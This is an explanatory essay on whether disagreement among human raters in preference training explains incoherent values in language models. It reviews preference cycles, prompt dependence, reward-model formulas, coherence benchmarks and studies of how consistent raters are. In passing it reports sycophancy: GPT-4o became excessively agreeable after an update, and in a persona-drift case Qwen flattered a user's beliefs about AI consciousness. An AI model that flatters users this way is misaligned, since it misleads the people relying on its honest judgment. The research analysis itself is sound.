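# Whether disagreement among human raters explains incoherent values in language models

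## What are incoherent values, and how do many raters enter training?

People ask large language models, which are computer programs that generate text, for advice, judgments of other people's conduct and choices between outcomes. The answers express values, at least in the sense that they rank some things above others. A model has incoherent values when the preferences or judgments it expresses contradict each other across choices, wordings or conversations. One possible explanation is that developers train these models on ratings from many people, who disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves.

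A *preference cycle* occurs when a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found one in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a set of questions about a runaway car that must hit one party or another, and repeatedly asked the model which of two people to sacrifice. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. A consistent ranking would then have it sacrifice the athlete rather than the old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman. Economists call preferences without such cycles transitive, so a cycle violates transitivity. It also means that no one is the most protected, because for each of the three people there is another whom the model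 protects more.

*Prompt dependence* is a change in a value judgment caused by wording, option order or format that leaves the question's meaning unchanged. For example, suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. You could ask a model whether to leave the meeting to help, or whether to stay in the meeting rather than help. Answering "no" to both is useless as advice because the answers contradict each other. The example comes from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, an article about experiments by the psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the four chat models in those experiments leaned towards "no" however the question was worded, so rephrasing alone could flip a recommendation. The human participants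 were much more consistent. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" to ten newer frontier models and found that the form of the question had some effect on every one.

Some mirrored questions change more than the words, though. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) asks whether to have a friend, who is waiting for instructions, put down a badly injured deer. In a second version, the friend will do it unless stopped, and the question is whether to step in. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer suffering in the first version and dead in the second, and the paper counts this pair of answers as a bias towards inaction. It may be one, but someone who sincerely thinks that intervening needs more justification than standing by could answer "no" twice without contradiction. Tests of this kind bear on incoherence only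 for those who reject that moral view.

*Persona instability* is a shift in the character, traits or professed values that a model displays, within a conversation or between conversations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe a long exchange about AI consciousness between the model Qwen 3 32B and a role-played user. At first the model said, "I am not aware in the way you are." The user kept pushing and mentioned that family members were worried, and the model eventually reassured the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Changing its mind for a reason would not have been incoherent, but Lu and colleagues think the model was flattering the user's beliefs and had not reconsidered the question. In the lines they quote, the user insists more than argues. Researchers call this kind of gradual shift persona drift, which *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn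 LLM Conversations* (2026) describes as moving away from the personality the provider specified.

None of these descriptions requires a model to want anything. Chawla and colleagues write that a model's choices can look *as if* they came from a ranking, whatever produces them.

### Where raters act

Developers build a chat model in stages, and people contribute to each stage in a different role.

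In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The people who matter at this stage are writers who produced the text for their own purposes, and nobody grades what the model does with it. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

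Those later stages make up post-training. The first is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers, again word by word. People write these examples, unless developers have another model write them.

Human raters enter during preference training. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviews 95 papers from the years when the method took shape. Usually, the model writes two or more answers to one prompt, and a rater says which is best. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer that raters chose. The first model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters take part only in comparing the answers, and after that the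 reward model stands in for all of them at once.

Nearly all the studies in Kirk and colleagues' review used crowdworkers hired through platforms such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and Surge AI. Most of the studies gave raters no way to say that neither answer was good, so a rater with no real view still had to give a verdict.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a variant of this recipe that adjusts the model directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows the judge to be either a human labeler or a scoring model, and training on a model's judgments is called AI feedback. Lambert adds a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer without relying on anyone's preferences. A contradiction that is absent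 from the base model and present in the finished one probably comes from post-training. But post-training includes much more than human ratings, so the raters need not be the cause.

### From verdicts to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a single number, its score, and the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between the two scores. In the form that *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives for reward models, with $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the scores,

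$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred to answer 2}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Take an answer with a score of 2 and another with a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a rater picks the first. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

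Training works in the opposite direction, from verdicts to scores. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the first answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. If 73 of 100 verdicts on this pair favor the first answer, the total penalty is smallest when the scores differ by ln(73/27), which is about 1.

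The reward model learns the same scores whether 73 people firmly prefer the first answer and 27 firmly prefer the second, or all 100 are nearly indifferent and each would pick the first answer about 73 times in 100.

Giving each answer a single score also rules out preference cycles. If answer 1 scores above answer 2, and answer 2 above answer 3, then answer 1 scores above answer 3. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that a standard Bradley-Terry reward model therefore cannot represent a cycle. Raters as a group can easily have one, however. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that three labelers, each with a consistent ranking, are enough to produce a cyclic majority. Anyone who attributes a model's cycles to its raters has to explain how the cycles survive reward modeling, or how training produces them afterwards.

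### What depends on there being many raters

The rater explanation is probably attractive because of a comparison with childhood, but that comparison is very weak evidence. A few familiar caregivers correct a child over years, while a great many strangers correct a model. A child can learn that one grandparent minds swearing and the other does not, and can keep the two apart. The standard training record for a reward model contains a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but doesn't identify the rater. The comparison therefore suggests that a model has to blend standards that a child could sort by person, and that fewer or better-known raters would make its values steadier. However, caregivers also contradict each other and themselves. Children can ask why, and they do not start out by absorbing the writing of millions of authors, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of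 the number of correctors from these other differences. Human values are not all that coherent either. Adults who grew up with a handful of caregivers still choose differently when the same treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate", a classic finding that *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites in its critique of human feedback. The comparison does suggest the hypothesis that the number of raters matters, but testing it requires knowing which defects in human feedback depend on that number at all.

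Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers treat every rating as a preference when many are something else. Some ratings have no preference behind them, some are artifacts of how the question was asked, and others reflect real differences in what people value. To judge whether a crowd of raters is to blame for incoherent values, it helps to ask how many raters it takes for each of these problems to arise.

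*Rater noise is random error in raters' judgments. It includes inconsistency within one rater, who might prefer the shorter of two answers on Monday and the longer one on Thursday for no reason. A single rater can produce any amount of noise, and adding more raters reduces its effect. If each rater errs independently on 30% of comparisons, a majority vote of nine raters errs on about 10%.

*Rater disagreement* means stable differences between raters in what they prefer. For example, one rater wants a distressed user to get information, another wants the user to get comfort, and both would give the same verdict again next week. Ghafouri and colleagues would ask whether the two differ in their values or in how they read the word "helpful" in the instructions. Clearer instructions could fix the second problem but not the first. Either way, the difference is stable, so adding more raters will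 not average it away and will only give a more exact estimate of how the population divides.

*Shared rater bias* is a distortion that most raters have in common, such as sensitivity to wording or a weakness for flattery. Adding more raters does not reduce it. OpenAI ran into something like this in April 2025, when an update made its model GPT-4o excessively agreeable. The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which OpenAI thought may have caused the problem in combination with other changes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term feedback. Users' tendency to like being agreed with was enough to cause this, even if they did not disagree with one another about anything.

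If a developer replaced the crowd with one person who rates everything, the disagreement between raters would disappear, but the noise and bias would remain. Raters could also make a model incoherent without disagreeing at all. If every rater favors a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate over the same treatment described as having a 10% mortality rate, a model that learns their verdicts perfectly will be prompt-dependent. How inconsistent real raters are is an empirical question, but even a very high level of inconsistency would not show that having *many* raters causes the problem.

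A single rater may hold several standards and answer from whichever is most prominent in their mind at the time, a view of political opinion that Ghafouri and colleagues take from survey research. Such a rater's answers would vary as if they came from several people. Under the definitions above, that variation counts as noise, though it may have more structure than the word suggests.

### Three candidate causes

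A model's incoherent values could come from its raters or from pretraining, when it learns to continue the writing of millions of people, including their incompatible opinions, before any rater sees its answers. Chawla and colleagues name both sources in the same passage, citing writers with incompatible values and annotators who apply different value systems. Their results concern the pattern of a finished model's choices, which does not reveal which of the two sources produced it.

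A researcher measures a model's preferences with an *instrument*, meaning a prompt format and a rule for scoring the replies, and the instrument can create contradictions of its own. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to a change of labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Huang points out that a reply of "yes" to a yes/no question is at once a verdict, a particular word and often the option printed first, and a model may be responding to any of these. Such contradictions can still come partly from the model, because a respondent with settled views would give the same answer under either set of labels. If a model does not, training left it open to that kind of influence, and one can still ask which stage of training did so.

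The causes can also work together. Huang found that the form of the question mattered most on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided, and hardly at all where it leaned firmly one way. Suppose raters split evenly over a moral question. The two answers then get nearly equal scores, preference training gives the model little push toward either, and the wording of the prompt determines which one it gives. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, removing either the disagreement or the effect of wording would remove the contradiction. Persona instability may also have mixed causes. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports an argument by the blogger Nostalgebraist that post-training never coherently defines the assistant the model is meant to play, and that the model fills the gaps from pretraining text and from training examples that describe quite different assistants.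 On this account, the characters come from the people who wrote those texts and examples, post-training selects loosely among them, and the user's next message may determine which one appears.

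## How often do models' preferences contradict each other?

The cycle between the athlete, the executive and the old woman is a single case, so we can't infer from it how common cycles are. If you toss a coin to settle each of the three choices between A, B and C, there are eight equally likely patterns of results, and two of them are cycles. Choosing at random therefore produces a cycle 25% of the time. If disagreement among raters had completely scrambled a model's preferences, its rate of cycles should be close to that.

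### One ranking predicts most choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found a far lower rate. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid that devastates the Earth. They asked each of 23 chat models which of two states it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times, and they also presented each pair in both orders.

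From the counts they estimated a utility for every outcome, a number for how strongly the model favors it. They used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome x varies from one choice to the next around an average $\mu_x$ with a spread $\sigma_x$. The probability of choosing x over y is then

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

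where s is the combined spread of the two outcomes and Φ plays the part that the logistic function has in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the averages differ by 1 and the combined spread is also 1, x wins 84% of the time. Like Bradley-Terry scores, these utilities cannot reproduce a cycle, so where a language model's choices go round in a circle, the fit has to get at least one of them wrong.

Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on choices they had held back. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The researchers also looked for cycles directly by drawing outcomes three at a time. The probability of a cycle fell steeply as capability rose, dropping below 1% in the largest models.

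The 1% figure is low partly because of how Mazeika and colleagues handled the order of the options. Even strong models sometimes chose the same letter whichever outcome it labelled. On such pairs, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues averaged the answers over both orders, which counts such a pair as a tie. They argue that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by sticking to one letter, and their utilities did fit better after averaging. That seems plausible for close pairs. But the 1% leaves out any contradiction between a model's answers to the same question in two different orders, and someone who asks about such a pair only once will get whichever answer the order produces.

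Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the exercise with seven newer models. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, country or animal species. They set aside 5% of the pairs in each group for testing. On average, the fitted utilities predicted the model's choice on 94.4% of these pairs, so about one choice in 18 went against the ranking. The 28 results ranged from 88.9%, for two models on the policies, to 100%.

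In both of these studies nothing followed from the model's choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they had picked. In one experiment the tasks were questions, most of them from the website Quora, and each model saw 900 pairs. Cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of -0.67 between the two. (A value of -1 would mean that they lie exactly on a falling line.)

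That correlation is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the raw choices, without correcting for the order of the options. If a model always picks the first option and the order is random, its choices are random too, so a quarter of its triads will be cycles even though it has no preferences about the questions. Some models came close to this. On a second set of tasks, taken from real occupations, Llama 3.3 70B favored the first option over the second by a factor of 257. When Wang and colleagues removed the models with strong position bias, the correlation on the Quora questions weakened to -0.60 across the remaining 14 models. The rank correlation weakened to -0.43, which could easily be chance with so few models. On the occupational tasks, the correlation was only -0.25 across 13 models, which is statistically indistinguishable from no relationship.

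Wang and colleagues consider the unfiltered figure more representative because cyclic preferences are incoherent whether position bias or something deeper produced them. That is right for someone using a model, but the unfiltered figure is the wrong one for finding the cause, because a model can have a habit of picking the first option without any disagreement among raters. After filtering, only a moderate trend remains, on one of the two sets of tasks.

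Orderly choices are also weak evidence of what a model will do outside the test. Zhou and Ackerman had their seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their piece won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other models then judged the pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for. Excluding ties, they preferred the piece written for the favored outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The judges could recognize better work, since pieces written under explicit instructions to make a great effort won 76.8% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues did find that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, but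 this still measures stated preferences. Together, these results support coherence among the preferences a model expresses, but give little reason to think that it works towards the outcomes it ranks highly.

### Better versions that lose

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, think that this evidence is too easy to obtain. They argue that one can often fit a ranking to choices among a fixed list of outcomes, and that the real test is whether the values carry over to new cases. This objection is a little too strong against Mazeika and colleagues, because no ranking would predict held-back choices so well if the model chose haphazardly. But the held-back choices only put familiar outcomes into new pairs, whereas Ajayi and colleagues wrote new outcomes. Their principle is that if a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A to B when A is improved by adding more of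 whatever makes it worth choosing.

They applied it by building seven-step ladders, each with one of the original outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues as its fourth step. MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, a set of slides from the lab that ran the study, gives an example whose fourth step is "A human is happy for ten minutes." On the first step, the person feels a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes. On the seventh, the happiness is more intense than anything the person has ever experienced.

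Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 146 ladders, human reviewers flagged 35 for revision, and GPT-5.5 then audited the whole set. A ladder could stay only if GPT-5.5 put its seven shuffled steps in exactly the right order. The standard was much looser for whether each step changed only the intended property. GPT-5.5 cleared every step of only nine ladders, but Ajayi and colleagues dropped just the 22 that clearly failed and let the 115 inconclusive ones through to the other checks. The final set has 100 ladders, some of which probably vary more than one property at a time.

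When two steps of the same ladder stood side by side, models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The trouble began when Ajayi and colleagues compared each step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, such as one saying that an alligator is saved from death. They ran 20 trials for each pair, ten in each order, and recorded how often the ladder step won. One ladder and one fixed statement therefore give a curve of seven win rates, $p_1$ to $p_7$. The curve is strictly monotone, in their terms, if it never falls:

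$$p_1 \leq p_2 \leq p_3 \leq p_4 \leq p_5 \leq p_6 \leq p_7$$

A curve that runs 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 passes. If the fifth figure were 0.45, the curve would fail because the fifth step would win one trial fewer than the fourth, even though the rest of the curve still rises. Each model has 3,000 curves, one for each pairing of 100 ladders with 30 fixed statements, and its score is the percentage that pass.

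A dip matters because it can complete a preference cycle. Suppose a model chooses mild happiness over saving the alligator, saving the alligator over ordinary happiness, and, when asked directly, ordinary happiness over mild happiness. These choices contradict each other regardless of how much anyone else thinks an alligator is worth. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, an open model, has two dips in its curve for the happiness ladder against the alligator, one between the third and fourth steps and one between the sixth and seventh.

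Across 16 configurations, where a model tested with and without reasoning counts as two, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. That average includes one base model. The 15 post-trained configurations average 62.8%, and they range from 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with it. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which may have helped it a little. Reasoning means here that the model works through the question in writing before it answers. Ajayi and colleagues tested six post-trained models both ways:

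| Model | Curves that pass, without reasoning | Curves that pass, with reasoning | Curves with a rising trend, without reasoning | Curves with a rising trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
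| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the scores of five of the six models, by as much as 33 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Nano, and lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's by about nine. Size mattered less than the earlier studies would suggest. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, scored 60.0%, slightly higher than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may make values more coherent. I would not put much weight on that conjecture, because Nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5.4 family, had the lowest score of all the post-trained models.

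### A flat curve passes

The two right-hand columns of the table show a weakness in the score, which is that a curve can pass without a detectable rise. Ajayi and colleagues checked for a rise with a standard statistical test of whether the ladder statement wins more often as the steps improve. Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest share of passing curves but the lowest share with a detectable rise. 80.1% of its curves pass and only 58.0% rise detectably, so at least 22% of all its curves pass without a detectable rise.

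These curves are flat or nearly flat. If a model chooses the ladder statement in all 20 trials at every step, the win rates are seven ones and the curve passes, as it would with seven zeros. A flat curve can reflect coherent values. For example, someone might choose to save a life rather than give a stranger ten minutes of happiness, however intense the happiness. But a flat curve provides no evidence that the model tracks the differences between the steps when it compares them with something else. In the extreme case, a model ignores the content and always answers "A". The ladder statement then wins exactly ten of the 20 trials at every step, so all 3,000 of the model's curves are flat at 0.5 and it gets a perfect score for coherence.

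The score therefore mixes consistency with decisiveness. A model whose win rates vary within the middle of the range has six chances to fail on each curve, while a model that nearly always picks one side has hardly any. This makes it hard to interpret comparisons between models, or between results with and without reasoning. Reasoning reduced the share of curves with a rising trend in all six models. For Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super, this reduction is larger than the gain in passing curves, so flatter curves could account for the entire improvement. For the three GPT-5.4 models, the gain is larger than the reduction, so some of their improvement probably has another cause.

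The score can also be too harsh, because it treats a fall from 0.50 to 0.45 like a fall from 1 to 0. Small falls are compatible with a consistent Thurstonian ranking, since a better step can win less often if its combined spread is larger. Suppose one step has an average utility 1 above the fixed statement's, with a combined spread of 1. It wins 84% of the time. A better step, with an average 1.2 above the statement's and a combined spread of 1.5, wins only 79% of the time.

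However, most of the dips probably don't have such a harmless explanation. Ajayi and colleagues ran all the trials at temperature 0, where a model gives its most likely reply every time, so ten repetitions of a prompt are usually ten copies of one answer. They report that win rates mostly lay near 0 or 1. A dip therefore tends to be a real change of answer in at least one of the two orders. The 20 trials also amount to little more than two separate observations, so the test for a rising trend, which counts all 20, makes the evidence for a trend look stronger than it is.

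### Why both results can be right

The cycle rate below 1% and the failure rate of 37% measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues' rate is the probability that three outcomes form a cycle. A ladder curve contains 21 such triads, each made up of two steps and the fixed statement, and a single cyclic triad makes the whole curve fail. If every failing curve of the post-trained models contained exactly one cycle, the rate per triad would be 37% divided by 21, or about 1.8%. For Opus 4.6 with reasoning, it would be just under 1%. The true rates could be higher, since one curve can contain several cycles, or lower, since some dips produce none, but they are probably much closer to 1% than to the 25% that coin flips would produce.

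How often contradictions appear also depends on how close the options are. Imagine a chooser who ranks A above B and B above C, gets each of these close comparisons wrong 10% of the time, and never errs between A and C, which are far apart. A cycle requires both close comparisons to go wrong, which happens 1% of the time if the errors are independent. If each of the six moves up a ladder instead has an independent 10% chance of producing a dip, only 53% of the curves will pass (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). The same 10% rate can therefore look like near-perfect coherence on the first test and serious incoherence on the second. Real errors need not be independent, and Mazeika and colleagues deliberately asked more about outcomes that seemed close, so these figures only illustrate how much the results of two fair tests can differ.

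Ajayi and colleagues' results fit this reading. They fitted a simple model to 80% of the data for each ladder, and for about 95% of ladders, a statement's position on the ladder helped predict the remaining choices. Language models therefore respond to the steps in general but contradict themselves at particular ones.

By contrast, Zhou and Ackerman found that fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number of people or animals saved, for example from one giant panda to 60, with a rank correlation of 0.9998. Ajayi and colleagues had excluded outcomes that vary only in number. Models may order quantities easily but make mistakes on differences of degree that they have to infer from a description, such as that between a "mild" and a "notably strong" happiness. But part of the contrast comes from the method. A fitted utility pools many choices, which hides an occasional contradiction,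 whereas the ladder score is designed to detect it.

Choices between investments show a similar pattern. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models' preferences were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. But moving an option within the list could change how much a model valued it, and so could adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the others. These changes mostly affected the strength of a preference rather than its direction, so they became visible only where the model was close to indifferent. Huang found much the same with yes/no questions about moral dilemmas. The direction of a preference can also depend on the kind of question. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes models that pick one gamble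 and then put a higher price on the other.

Any cause of incoherent values must therefore leave most of a model's ranking intact. It must produce contradictions, random or otherwise, mainly among options the model rates about equally, including pairs the model orders correctly when it compares them directly. It must also be consistent with the effect of reasoning. Turning reasoning on more than doubled the share of GPT-5.4 Nano's curves that passed, even though the model had the same raters either way. Disagreement among raters could still be part of the explanation if people agree when one option is clearly better and disagree when the options are close. But so could anything else that affects a model's choice when it has little reason to prefer either option.

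## How consistent are human raters?

Raters often contradict each other, and they contradict themselves more than one might expect. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, screened them, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the contractors agreed with each other about which answer was better 72.6% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, even the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

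Anthropic gave its raters more freedom. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that crowdworkers mostly followed their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, so the group of raters behind a model can be quite small.

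Whether low agreement is a fault depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers should want high agreement if raters are there to apply the developer's own judgment or to report facts, but that raters who represent a divided public should disagree.

An agreement rate of 73% is a little under halfway from chance (50%) to perfect agreement, but it doesn't show why people disagree. If everyone has the same preferences but each person gives the wrong verdict 16% of the time, two people will agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). The rate is the same if nobody errs and, on every pair of answers, 84% of people prefer one and 16% prefer the other. The first case is pure rater noise and the second is pure rater disagreement. Telling them apart requires asking the same person the same question twice.

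### Asking the same person twice

Researchers rarely ask raters to repeat a comparison, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test. Ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Three days later they judged 75 of the comparisons again, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Models' choices are also inconsistent mainly between close options, but the same would be true of any inconsistent chooser, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that models learned their inconsistency from raters.

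Some of these people may have switched to "about the same" instead of reversing their choice, and with only 75 comparisons the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. An error rate of 20% on each occasion would explain the 68% figure (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two people with identical tastes and that error rate would also agree only 68% of the time, which is less often than OpenAI's contractors did. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but people's own inconsistency could plausibly account for most of the disagreement between them.

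People are more consistent at some other rating tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity. People may find it harder to be consistent when judging which answer is better.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases where the same person had rated two items with similar prompts. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful various requests are, from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to measure how close two prompts were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts, and kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by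 15 points or more, as they did in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Both figures probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers, so in the others the rater was scoring two different texts. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues considered one request more harmful than the other. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater gave the more harmful request a clearly higher score, as a coherent rater should. The other three pairs make the same request in different words, so they are a better test of consistency. On those pairs, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

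Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs. This figure is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%, and it seems to come from a far larger pool of pairs that they used in a robustness check.

The most striking cases are exact repeats, where the prompt, answer and model were all the same. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and a chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The scores differed by an average of 35 points across 44 such pairs. But the researchers selected these pairs because their scores differed by at least 15 points, and they don't say how many exact repeats received similar scores, so we can't tell from these pairs how often people contradict themselves this badly.

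### Ratings without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues think that a person who rated the same greeting 10 and then 100 had no preference about it and gave a number because the task required one. Survey researchers call such a response a *non-attitude*. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time. When surveys add an "I don't know" option, the distribution of answers can change dramatically.

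A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot, based on whichever reasons come to mind. When a chatbot declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model, one PRISM rater scored the reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The rater may have thought of the reply as balanced when scoring it 87 and as evasive when scoring it 54.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 exact repeats as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four looked like careless reading. For example, one rater gave a 47 and a 1 to a chatbot that had only repeated the user's words. Only one case looked like a real but unsettled conviction. The researchers inferred this from the content and the scores, without interviewing the raters. They also considered whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that they classified all 18 greetings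 and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. People failed to notice, or at least to object, in 91% of these 200 cases, though 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate". People can choose carefully and still forget what they chose, or not bother to complain, so the experiment is better evidence about their explanations than about their choices.

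This difference matters for the rater explanation because non-attitudes should vary randomly and mostly average out, while a cue that sways most people's constructed preferences in the same direction produces a bias that raters share.

Two of the reworded pairs in PluriHarms illustrate this. On a pair about taking an app apart to find its security weaknesses, 22.2% of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the average changed by only about one point because the differences went in both directions. The other pair is about tampering with a nuclear reactor. One version asks how to override the boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximize power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Here 24.2% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, including one who gave 100 and 0, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7.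 Adding raters would only measure that 15-point gap more precisely. The gap may be partly rational, since "maximize reactor power output" sounds more like a legitimate engineering goal, and a single researcher decided that the two versions were equivalent.

### Errors that do not cancel

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters gave different average scores from consistent ones, so dropping the inconsistent raters changed the results. For each rater, they compared how much scores varied among requests on one theme, such as privacy, with how much that person's scores varied overall. The less variable half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average. For 18.6% of prompts, filtering out the more variable raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful.

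For example, suppose a score above 50 counts as "harmful". Two steady raters give a request 62 and 58, and three erratic ones give it 48, 45 and 40. The majority verdict is "not harmful", but it becomes "harmful" if you drop the erratic raters. Hiring more raters of the same two kinds would not help, because the erratic ones err mostly in one direction.

Inconsistency may not be what flips the verdicts, however. The measure is based on how much a rater's scores vary, not on whether they contradict each other. Someone who considers some privacy requests harmless and others serious will have variable scores, while someone who condemns them all will look both steady and strict. Some of the 13-point gap may therefore come from the way the researchers defined inconsistency. The 18.6% may also combine two comparisons. An appendix reports 17 flipped prompts when only the steadier half votes and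 11 when only the more variable half does. If the figure pools these, filtering out the variable raters flips only about 11% of verdicts. Chance could also account for some of the flips, because the researchers drew five raters at a time.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered ratings, so it is unknown whether filtering would make a model more coherent or merely stricter. Screening out inconsistent raters would also be difficult, because demographic, political and psychological traits did little to predict inconsistency.

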